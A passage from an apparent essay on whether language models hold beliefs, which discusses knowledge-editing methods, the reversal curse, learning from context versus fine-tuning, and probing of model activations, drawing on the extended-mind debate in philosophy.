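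Once the model has split the question, it needs only one fact for each subquestion, and it carries the result forward by copying a name into the next one. MeLLo leaves the splitting to the model but tells it when to split, when to check and what to do about a contradiction. Chen and colleagues' successor, GMeLLo, leaves it even less to do. For a question about the capital of the country of citizenship of the child of Eeyore's creator, the model only has to produce the chain of relations:

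Eeyore → creator → child → country of citizenship → capital

Software turns this chain into a formal query and runs it on Wikidata with the edits applied. If the query result differs from the model's own answer, the system uses the query result. GPT-J scored 76.3 per cent this way on single instances, compared with 20.3 for MeLLo in the same table. The database now stores the facts and does the chaining, so the higher score doesn't show that GPT-J's beliefs propagate better with GMeLLo. A multi-hop score measures the whole system, and it becomes weaker evidence about the model's beliefs as the system does more of the inference outside the model.

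### Otto's notebook

One response is to count the store as part of the believer. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar view about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, because the notebook entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

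They did not want to credit people with believing everything in every book they own, so they listed four features of Otto's case. He relies on the notebook constantly, can get at its contents easily, trusts what he finds without further thought, and wrote it there because he had accepted it. They were unsure whether the fourth feature was necessary.

MeLLo's store meets the condition of constant use, since the software searches it for every subquestion. It meets the condition of easy access less well, because with 3,000 instances in the store, the software often has to pick one sentence out of thousands and can miss the right one if the subquestion is badly worded. Otto's notebook would be similarly hard to use if it ran to thousands of pages without an index.

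The condition of trust is harder to judge. MeLLo's prompt tells the model to accept any retrieved fact that contradicts its draft, but models don't always follow a correct note. Zhao and Wu tested five models, without MeLLo's check, on questions where the weights still held the old fact. Even with the correct note in the prompt, the models gave the old answer in 4.9 to 46.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the data set. When the store kept both an old and a revised version of a fact, Qwen3-8B gave the outdated one 53 per cent of the time, a problem Otto can avoid by crossing out the old address.

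The store fails the last condition because an engineer wrote the entries and the model never accepted them beforehand. But a fact that an engineer writes into the weights with ROME also fails it, so this condition gives no reason to prefer one place to the other.

Some critics say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that nobody describes Inga as believing only that the address is in her memory, and that the extra step explains nothing in either case. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), object that a tool does not become part of a mind by being connected to one. They add that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. The sentences in MeLLo's store certainly get their meaning from people, but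 it is disputed whether anything in a language model's weights has meaning of its own. Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), argues that human memory works so differently from a notebook that psychology gains little by treating them as one kind of thing.

Daniel Weiskopf's objection, in *Patrolling the Mind's Boundaries* (2008), bears most directly on propagation. He argues that a person's beliefs adjust to one another as they change, and that notebook entries do not. If Otto changes the museum's address, the address he wrote down for the museum's café stays the same. Similarly, adding an entry to MeLLo's store that Sunak is Prime Minister does not change an existing entry that the Prime Minister's wife is Carrie Johnson. MeLLo works out the consequences of an edit again for each question and never writes them back to the store. By Weiskopf's standard,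 the entries are not beliefs, however well the whole system answers questions.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, though, MeLLo's success doesn't support the conclusion that belief-like states are in inference over context rather than in the stored weights. On their view, Otto has his belief while the notebook is closed, so an entry in a reliable store could be a belief before a question brings it into the context. A fact in the weights that the model reliably recalls, writes down and reasons from would then have at least as good a claim to being a belief as a sentence in a separate file.

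## The same facts learned from context and by training

Comparisons of editing methods give a model different information depending on the method. A prompt states the new fact in a sentence, whereas ROME adjusts a matrix until the model completes one sentence differently. In a fairer comparison, researchers put a set of documents in a model's context, train a copy of the model on the same documents, and ask both the same questions. If the facts are invented, neither copy can have learned them before, so a difference in the answers should come from how each received them.

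### The reversal curse

The simplest consequence of a fact is the same fact stated in reverse. If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented statements of this kind. The models could produce the title from Barrington's name, but not her name from the title. The researchers named this failure the reversal curse.

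Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be as directional as a ROME edit, and the training objective may explain why. Training on the sentence about Barrington rewards the model for predicting the title after the name, but not for predicting the name after the title.

Unlike a multi-hop question, a reversed question requires only one fact. A second fact that is missing or stored in too early a layer therefore can't explain why a model fails to answer the reversed question.

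### One set of documents, two uses

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a controlled comparison of learning from context and learning by training, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. To test the model, they compared the probabilities it gave to several candidate answers, without showing it the candidates.

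On Berglund's invented celebrities, the model chose the right name for a description almost every time when it had the whole data set in its context. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was almost always wrong, although guessing among the four names would be right a quarter of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model preferred those names whatever the question. The near-zero score therefore reflects this learned preference as well as a failure to infer the name from the description.

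The gap was smaller on other tests. In one data set, which compared things with nonsense names ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), context had a noticeable but smaller advantage on reversals. Another contained syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Fine-tuning did better than chance on these, but much worse than context. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model can get some syllogisms right by association alone, since "troff" and "yomp" both occur near "glon".

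Their largest data set described a hierarchy of 110 real categories under invented names. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony", and 2,200 short articles stated the facts. A model that learned that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony. Context was again better overall, but two results complicate the picture:

- Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals here. The other facts in the articles may have helped. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may connect eagles with birds more easily if it has also read that eagles have wings.
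- Context gave almost no advantage on categories about which the articles stated a single fact, the parent category. These questions remained hard either way.

The two conditions did not match exactly. For the largest data sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because the model did worse with very long contexts and the documents repeated many facts. They also tested only one model. Even so, that model inferred many more consequences from text in its context than from text it had trained on, and the comparison used no special editing method.

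### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider weakness. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. They had learned where the food and water were when they had no use for either, and later used that knowledge for a new goal.

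The researchers describe the weakness in general terms. Suppose a model trains on a text x, such as "Plato taught Aristotle", and learns to do a task t correctly, such as answering "Who did Plato teach?" The same text could also answer another task t′, such as "Who taught Aristotle?" They claim that training on x and t will not in general enable the model to answer t′ later without x in its context, even if it has learned to do tasks like t′ and would answer correctly with x in context.

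Their proposed remedy is retrieval, which they compare to episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. A model given an "oracle" that always put a relevant training document in its context overcame many of the failures. It still had to learn to use retrieved documents, which it did from training examples in which an earlier part of a text helped with a later part. Because the oracle never fails, the result doesn't show how well a real search would work, and search was one of MeLLo's main difficulties.

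The rats behaved as if they had stored a belief about where the water was and could combine it with a new desire when they became thirsty. On this account, what a language model learns in training is tied more closely to the task it was learned for. The researchers acknowledge that models sometimes apply a fact from one training document to a question about another, but usually with low accuracy.

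Retrieval also does well with real news. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three 7-billion-weight models using Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024, after the models' training data ended. The unaltered models scored 28 to 33 per cent on four-option multi-hop questions. Further training on the descriptions raised scores only to 32 to 39 per cent, whereas retrieving passages from them raised scores to 65 to 75 per cent. Training on questions and answers did best, at 81 to 88 per cent.

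That last result may not show that weights can beat context, because many of the training questions may have covered what the test asked. One language model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, both from the same passages. The poor result for training on the articles may also be due to the training method rather than to storage in weights. The researchers trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, a method called LoRA, and heavier training might have achieved more.

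### One fact or two entries

If training in one direction causes the reversal curse, training in both directions should prevent it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried two ways to do this without writing out reversed sentences. The first used BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling gaps in a sentence using the words on both sides. The second used Gemma, a model that reads from left to right. Before each full sentence, they put a copy with some words missing, so that the model had to use later words in the copy to restore the missing ones.

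Both methods worked to some extent. On the celebrity data, BERT answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 per cent, whereas accuracy was close to zero after standard training. When the researchers repeated the training but never put the gap where the celebrity's name was, accuracy fell to zero for both models. The models could answer questions such as "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" only if training had made them predict names from the rest of such sentences.

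Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' activations when answering in each direction. A single representation of the fact would probably make these activations unusually close to each other, but they were not. A simple classifier also could not find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, and in Gemma it could not distinguish the step to the reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

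Weights don't have to work this way, though. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small transformers on facts in which a single learned vector, rather than a name made of tokens, represented each person or relation. The training data gave both directions for one group of people and only one direction for another. The models learned the general rule connecting the two directions and applied it to the second group. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. A model scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

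The transformers stored these facts in their weights and still reversed them, so the trouble with reversal must come partly from how models represent things that have ordinary names. Wang and Sun suggest two causes, one of which is that a model may represent Barrington differently in its lower layers, when it reads her name, and in its upper layers, when it is about to write it. Shi found a similar mismatch after fine-tuning, between the activations for "the country she is a citizen of" and those for "Japan".

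The other suggested cause is interference between names. Let a and b be a model's vectors for two people, and let α and β be the MLP activations that produce them. If a training step of size η tries to reduce the error L, the vector for the first person changes by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The last term comes from what the model is learning about the other person. It is zero only if α and β do not overlap, and similar names tend to make them overlap. A ROME edit spreads to subjects with similar keys in a similar way, but here the spread happens in ordinary training.

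### Thinking before answering

A model can also draw consequences when it is asked a question, by writing out what it remembers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on a simplified version of the invented hierarchy, then showed it a few worked examples of recalling relevant facts and checking a possible answer, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. A second hierarchy, with different names and some different properties, appeared only in the first stage.

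When a question required a chain of facts, the trained model did far better than one that answered immediately. On syllogisms it came close to a model with all the documents in its context. It did about as well on the second hierarchy, although the researchers had never trained it to reason about those facts. The habit of recalling and combining facts had carried over to them, which extends what Balesni and colleagues found when they let models write out their steps.

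Pure reversals were still difficult, because no other fact leads to the answer. In one successful case, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It recalled one celebrity after another, including a hoverboard racer and an architect of a floating city, and rejected those whose descriptions didn't fit. This method uses every fact in the direction the model learned it. It fails if the right name never comes up or the model misremembers a description. Overall accuracy stayed well below that of a model with the facts in its context.

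As with written reasoning after a ROME edit, the premises came from the weights, and no one had worked out the conclusions beforehand.

### Training on the consequences

Propagation training does the work earlier, by changing the weights so that a fact's consequences come right without written reasoning. The most direct way is to add the consequences to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues used the model's own strength with context to produce them:

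1. A language model reads a sentence and writes rephrasings and reversals of it.
2. The model then reads the whole training set together with one document, and writes out what follows from that document in light of the others.
3. The researchers add this text to the original data and fine-tune on both.

The fine-tuned model then did as well on the celebrity reversals as the model that had the documents in its context, and better on many of the hierarchy tests. Everything in the added text followed from the original documents.

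Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, take this idea further by aiming for a model that is coherent and complete. A model is coherent if the statements it assigns high probability to are compatible with one another, and complete if it also assigns high probability to whatever those statements imply. They note that human belief is widely thought to be close to deductively closed in this way. Starting from a statement such as "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", the model generates statements that follow from it, such as that the UK is famous for country music, and others that contradict it. The model then labels these statements true or false, considering them together, and is trained on the result. Because every statement has endless consequences, training can cover only some of them.

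Distillation from context doesn't need a list of consequences in the same sense. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, start with a sentence d that defines something new, such as ChatGPT. A language model writes five short continuations of it. Two copies of the model being updated then read each continuation c. The teacher has d in its context and the student does not. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's, by minimising:

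average over j of KL( p_teacher(· | d, c₁…cⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | c₁…cⱼ₋₁) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average covers only the tokens after the new name, because the student can't be expected to predict anything about ChatGPT before it reads the name. Ordinary training would teach the student only which token came next in the continuation, whereas this method also teaches it the probability the teacher gave every other token.

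The researchers tested this on questions that someone who knew the definition should find easy. For example, a model learns that *Dracula* is a horror series and must complete "Dracula makes me" with a word like "scared". These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | GPT-Neo | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 34.1 | 32.9 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 | 62.9 |
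| Distillation, continuations by the model itself | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9 | 65.3 |

Distillation did about as well as the prompt, and plain fine-tuning did nearly as well. The test may therefore depend more on association than on inference, since "horror" and "scared" often occur together. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy on other subjects by 15.9 points, compared with 1.6 for distillation. GPT-3.5 may also have added facts that weren't in the definition. Overall, Padmanabhan and colleagues still found that putting the information in the context worked clearly better than training on it.

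### Learning how to edit

PropMEND, which nearly doubled MEMIT's accuracy on the RippleEdits questions that needed an inference, needs no list of consequences when it makes an edit. It starts from the gradient, the change to the weights that would make the new sentence more probable. A second network g then transforms this gradient before the software applies it:

W̃ = W + g(∇L(f))

Here f is the new sentence, L is the usual training error on it, and W and W̃ are the weights before and after the edit. The network g learns from thousands of practice edits. After each one, the software asks the edited model questions about the consequences and adjusts g to reduce the average error on the answers:

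−(1/P) Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where qᵢ and aᵢ are the P questions and their answers. When Liu and colleagues used paraphrases of the edit in place of these questions, accuracy on consequences fell from 56.7 to 10.6 per cent in a smaller version of the system. The practice questions are therefore essential.

To find out how far PropMEND's skill extends, the researchers wrote stories about invented people and companies linked to well-known things. One says that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and a question asks for the currency of the country where he was born. They kept some of the well-known entities, some of the relations, or both out of the practice edits. The table gives the percentages of questions about consequences that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model answered correctly:

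| Method | Both seen in practice | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Story in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| MEMIT, better of two versions | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, larger network and more practice | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |

When the entities and relations were familiar, the weight edit worked as well as the prompt. When both were new, the weight edit was only 8.6 points better than no edit, while the prompt lost little of its advantage. Making the second network about 20 times larger and giving it over seven times as many practice stories brought the results in the first column close to 100 per cent but did not change those in the last column.

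### Editing the neighbours too

Other methods use rules to work out the consequences and edit each one into the weights. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,120 candidate rules from regularities in Wikidata and used a language model to select the generally valid ones. One rule is that if someone's father changes, their mother becomes the new father's spouse. When an edit triggers a rule, the software queries the model for the missing name, then edits the original fact and its consequence together. For the Sunak edit, software using a similar rule would look up Sunak's wife and store Akshata Murty as the Prime Minister's wife.

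With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised the score for logical generalisation on RippleEdits from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. The combined score for the two kinds of composition rose much less, from 34.3 to 37.4 per cent. It rose more with fine-tuning, from 33.4 to 47.2 per cent, so the small gain is partly due to MEMIT. Success on the edits themselves fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent with MEMIT, which works less well when it writes several facts about one subject at once.

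Editing related facts separately can also make them interfere with one another. If two facts have similar keys but need very different values, a large change to the weights is necessary, and this may damage other facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, therefore choose all the values together. For the edited fact and each of its consequences, they look for a value vᵢ that minimises:

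Σ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term rewards values that produce the right new objects. The second penalises large changes, especially when a fact's key resembles the key of a fact to preserve, so that dᵢ is high. The third keeps two values close when their keys are close, so that sᵢⱼ is large. The constants α and β set the weight of the penalties. If the chosen values still don't produce the right answers, the software rejects the edit, as it did for 3.7 per cent of requests.

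On Llama 3 8B, the composition score was 58.2 per cent, compared with 49.3 for the best alternative, and logical generalisation rose from 63.1 to 72.1. The other editors received the same related facts, so the gain came from planning the changes jointly rather than from a longer list of facts. But the software uses rules to decide which facts should change, and those facts may overlap with the facts in the benchmark's questions.

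### Usable facts or stored answers

Propagation training may succeed because the weights now hold a new fact that the model can use in inference, or because they hold the fact and, separately, a list of consequences that someone worked out in advance. A model with such a list would name Akshata Murty as the Prime Minister's wife without using the fact that Sunak is Prime Minister. If Sunak remarried and an engineer edited only the fact of who his wife is, the model could still name Murty as the Prime Minister's wife. Weiskopf's complaint that notebook entries don't adjust to one another would then also apply to the weights.

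Both readings predict correct answers to questions that training prepared the model for, so the evidence that helps distinguish them comes from other questions. The list reading fits ChainEdit's large gain on consequences covered by its rules and its small gain on composition with MEMIT. It also fits the complete failure on reversals when training never made the model predict the name. Chaudhry and colleagues also tested adding inferences to the training data. This helped on the hierarchy for which they had generated inferences, but it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the second hierarchy, because the training had not taught the model to draw consequences from new facts by itself.

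PropMEND is harder to classify. It makes each edit from the new sentence alone, without a list. But the second network could have learned which answers usually go with each familiar entity, such as the dollar and Washington with the United States, and could write those answers into the weights along with the fact. The near-perfect score on familiar material and the poor score on new material suggest that it does something like this. The intermediate scores, when only the entities or only the relations were new, suggest that it also learned something more general.

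The best evidence for the other reading comes from LEGIBLE, Shi's training method. Models trained this way answered most multi-hop questions correctly, although their training had not included the consequences of the new facts. They must have worked out those consequences from what they already knew about the new country.

Something can be a belief even if conclusions from it were stored in advance. Someone who hears that Sunak has become Prime Minister may think about what follows and later remember the conclusions without repeating the reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues compare their method to this kind of learning by thinking. But a person can also use the original belief when an unexpected question comes up, as Stich's test requires. No list of conclusions prepared in advance could cover every combination of that belief with others, including those acquired a moment ago.

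An experiment with invented facts comes close to that test. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, gave Qwen3-8B two-hop questions whose facts came from different places. Some were real facts that the model already knew. Others were invented, and reached the model either as text in its context or through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a second network generates from a text. The researchers also ran a harder version with two parallel chains that used the same relations but began with different entities. A model could not pass this version by noticing which answer went with the relation in the question. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, averaged over questions about the two chains in the last column:

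| First fact | Second fact | One chain | Two chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Context | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Context | Original weights | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Original weights | Adapter | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Adapter | Original weights | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Context | Adapter | 55.3 | 14.7 |
| Adapter | Context | 96.4 | 1.7 |

The model hardly ever combined the adapter's facts with its own. When the adapter held the second fact, the model gave the middle entity instead of the final answer 95 per cent of the time. The fall from 96.4 to 1.7 per cent in the last row also shows how misleading a multi-hop score can be when only one answer fits the relation. This result comes from a single system, and facts added by AlphaEdit or LEGIBLE did much better in Shi's tests, so it doesn't extend to every change of weights.

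The top two rows matter more for the argument about belief. The model combined facts from its original training with invented facts it had just read, and when there were two chains, it usually followed the right one. It couldn't have learned those answers during training, because half of each chain didn't exist then. So a model can use facts in its weights to make new inferences when the other premise is in the context, even though the same kind of model often fails to combine two facts that are both in its weights.

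## What a context changes inside the network

When a model combines a fact in its prompt with one from training, only its activations change, whereas a ROME edit changes its weights. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for any single token, a small weight change of the same form as ROME's could have the same effect as a context.

### A patch for one token

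The theorem concerns one block of a transformer, meaning an attention layer and the MLP layer after it. Suppose the prompt is "Rishi Sunak is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom. The wife of the Prime Minister is". Let a be the attention layer's output for one token of the second sentence when the first sentence is missing. When the first sentence is present, attention can also bring in information about Sunak, and the output becomes a + d, where d is the vector that the context adds.

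The MLP layer multiplies this output by its first matrix, W. (ROME edits the layer's second matrix.) With the context, the result is W(a + d), which equals Wa + Wd. To get the same result from a alone, one would have to add a matrix to W that turns a into Wd. Many matrices do this, and the smallest of them, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is:

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a cancels |a|² and leaves Wd. The rest of the MLP layer then receives the same input as it would with the context, so it produces the same output. Like ROME's update, ΔW has rank one.

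A two-dimensional example uses the same W as the earlier one for ROME:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], a = (1, 0), d = (0, 1)

With the context, the layer computes W(1, 1), which is (2, 1). To calculate the patch, Wd is (0, 1) and |a|² is 1, so the patch is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), or [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. Adding it to W gives [[2, 0], [1, 1]], and multiplying that by (1, 0) also gives (2, 1).

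The patch has no effect on another token in the same prompt with a = (0, 1), because multiplying the patch by this vector gives (0, 0). If the context adds d = (1, 0) to this token, the token needs a separate patch, [[0, 2], [0, 0]].

The model adds d to a and multiplies by W as usual. The patches are equivalent descriptions of the result, and the model never computes them. The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, and for a recurrent network in place of attention, so it cannot by itself explain why trained transformers use their context well. How well they use it depends on what attention puts into d.

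Dherin and colleagues also show that, as a context grows token by token, the patches can be written as steps of gradient descent, though they acknowledge that this is true of any series of additions to a matrix. Their experiments are more informative. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the patches pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error at a similar rate. Each new example changed the patch less and less in models with attention, but the patch did not converge in models with a recurrent layer.

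### From one block to a whole model

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries a + d past the MLP layer, so d reaches the block's output by a route the patch to W doesn't cover. Dherin and colleagues handle this by adding d to the MLP layer's bias, a constant vector added to its output. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that the original account of this bypass didn't quite match standard transformers. They corrected it and extended the theorem to every token and every block, each with a different rank-one patch. They tested the result only on small regression models.

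Most current language models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found substitutes for it. In Google's Gemma models, the first step of the MLP layer uses two matrices. Each gets a patch, and a change to a vector that scales the layer's output makes up for the bypass. In Llama and Falcon models, a patch to the second matrix does that job:

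ΔW′ = dyᵀ / |y|²

Here y is the vector that enters the second matrix, the one ROME edits. If C is the identity, the patch equals the ROME update for the key y and the gap d.

To test this, Goldwaser and colleagues asked Gemma 3 1B for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot and recorded the output of every block. They then removed the prompt and patched the blocks one after another so that each matched its recorded output, repeating this for every new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model always chose the same token as the prompted model. With 16-bit numbers, its choices matched 87.5 per cent of the time, or 100 per cent with a version of the update that is less sensitive to rounding. The method also worked on Falcon, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its prompt.

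These tests check the arithmetic, since the theorem guarantees a match apart from rounding errors. They don't show where the model stores a prompted fact, because infinitely many sets of patches would give the same output. Goldwaser and colleagues note that, in theory, patching the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They spread the patches over all the layers, partly to keep each one small. They also warn that the existence of such patches does not imply that a transformer runs a learning algorithm when it reads a prompt.

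### The same formula, used once or used always

Dherin and colleagues show that every rank-one patch with the right effect on a has the form (Wd)wᵀ / (wᵀa), for some vector w. The smallest patch has w = a. ROME's update has the same form, with the key k* in place of a and w = C⁻¹k*. The choice of w determines what the patch does to other inputs. This makes no difference when each token gets its own patch, but it matters a lot for ROME, because every token of every later prompt passes through the edited matrix.

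This difference could explain much of the prompt's advantage in propagation. Attention computes d separately for each token at each layer, so it can add a lot to a token related to Sunak and almost nothing to an unrelated one. A ROME edit adds the same vector to every token, scaled only by the token's overlap with k*, whether or not the token is relevant.

On this explanation, facts in the prompt propagate better because the model recomputes their effect for each token, and where they are stored matters only indirectly. But recomputation can't be strictly necessary, because PropMEND and LEGIBLE also make one fixed change to the weights, and new facts still propagated well with both in some tests. A fixed change can have varied effects if it involves many matrices and training has prepared it for varied questions. ROME's change involves one matrix, one key and one sentence to complete, so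 its failures have several possible causes besides the change being fixed.

The formula also makes it hard to separate a prompted fact from the weights. The context supplies the addition d, but the patch also contains W, which was learned in training, so the same d would have a different effect in a model with different weights.

### Freezing a context

A more direct test replaces all the token patches with one fixed change, which keeps the context's own effect and removes only the recomputation. In the two-dimensional example, the sum of the first two tokens' patches, [[0, 2], [1, 0]], works for both tokens. But suppose a third token has a = (1, 1), and the context is irrelevant to it, so d is zero. The fixed matrix changes this token's result by (2, 1) when it should change nothing. No other matrix works for all three tokens either, because a matrix's effect on (1, 1) is always the sum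 of its effects on (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore look for the best compromise. They collect a and d for a sample of tokens and choose the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

Δ = (Σ Wdᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For the three tokens above, this gives [[−2/3, 4/3], [2/3, −1/3]], and the result for every token is off by 2/3 in the first entry and 1/3 in the second. The formula is MEMIT's without C₀, the term that protects old facts. MEMIT fits values optimised to produce a new answer, whereas this method fits what attention added when the context was present.

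Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method to every layer of Gemma 3 1B. Some contexts were instructions, and others were small dictionaries of invented entries. The figures are percentages, and for translation they measure how close in meaning the answer was to the right word.

| Context | Original model with the context | Changed model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
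| Instruction to translate a French word | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Instruction to translate a Spanish word | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Instruction to name a capital or its country | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Dictionary with 4 entries | 100 | 100 |
| Dictionary with 16 entries | 100 | 98 |
| Dictionary with 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The fixed change worked well when one simple operation applied to every input. The largest loss was on capitals, although that context contained no new facts. The model already had the capitals in its weights and needed the context only to show what to do with a country's name. Freezing a context can therefore weaken a model's use of facts it learned in training.

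The dictionaries are closer to knowledge editing, and accuracy on them depended on how the question was worded. The researchers had calculated the change using questions such as "the value of [entry] is". When they asked instead what was stored under that entry, accuracy fell from 100 to 83.3 per cent with 4 entries and from 91 to 42.7 per cent with 32. They give no score for the original model on the reworded questions, but one would expect a fall like this from a fixed matrix, because a new wording produces new vectors a, and a matrix fitted to one set of vectors may not suit another.

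Mazzawi and colleagues blame overfitting and think that better regularisation, which penalises large changes, could help. More data might also help. When Dherin and colleagues froze the patches of a one-layer regression model, the gap between errors on new inputs and errors on fitted inputs shrank as the sample grew from 1 to 100. Padmanabhan and colleagues also turned a context into a fixed change, using distillation, and lost little. How much is lost by freezing therefore depends partly on the method. None of the frozen dictionaries was tested on a question that required an inference, so these results are evidence about recall under a new wording, and only indirect evidence about propagation.

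### States that follow the prompt

The patches describe how a context alters a block's output, but not what the altered activations represent. Researchers study that with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Chalmers describes probes that can recover a whole proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a model that has read a short text. One set finds the names and countries, and another matches each name to its country. The second set works because the activations for a matching pair share values in a certain subspace.

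In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tracked such a state as the evidence changed. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The prompt didn't state the mean or the spread, so the model must have inferred them from the list. The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve, and a probe could tell nine means apart with 87 per cent accuracy at the lowest layer and 99 per cent at the top.

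When the mean of the numbers jumped from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new mean. They also became more spread out, as if the model were uncertain which distribution the numbers came from, and took about 300 tokens to return to the right spread. The activations moved from one region to the other over the same period.

The researchers then changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. They tried to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards those for 700 moved the mean but made the predictions far too spread out. Moving them along the curve they formed kept the spread much closer to its original value. Steering changed the model's estimate at the last layer, just before the output, so these results don't show that the model would use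 the new estimate in further inferences. Sarfati and colleagues also note that their results cover only numbers.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, did something similar with ordinary text. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. A probe could predict these ratings to within about a point from activations recorded while the model read the story, before it was asked for a rating. Steering the activations towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The change thus spread to related judgements by similarity, whereas propagation in the editing tests requires a change to follow from a fact.

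The best evidence about inference comes from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for directions in a model's activations that separate true sentences from false ones, and treated a sentence's position along such a direction as something like an occurrent belief. In one test pair, stating "Four children are playing in some water" moved "The children are wet" towards "true". When the researchers left the text unchanged and shifted only the activations for the first sentence, the second sentence's position still tended to move. A sentence's position therefore seems to be part of how the model gets from premise to conclusion.

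There are two reasons for caution. Schouten and colleagues measured the effect on the conclusion with the same kind of probe, rather than by checking what the model went on to say. Premises that should have made no difference, including unrelated sentences and strings of random characters, also often changed the probe's reading of the conclusion. The researchers tested versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now old.

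### Playing a part

A state that changes with the prompt may also reflect a role the model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They made sure it still did so when the prompt told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. They then gave the model a pre-written conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

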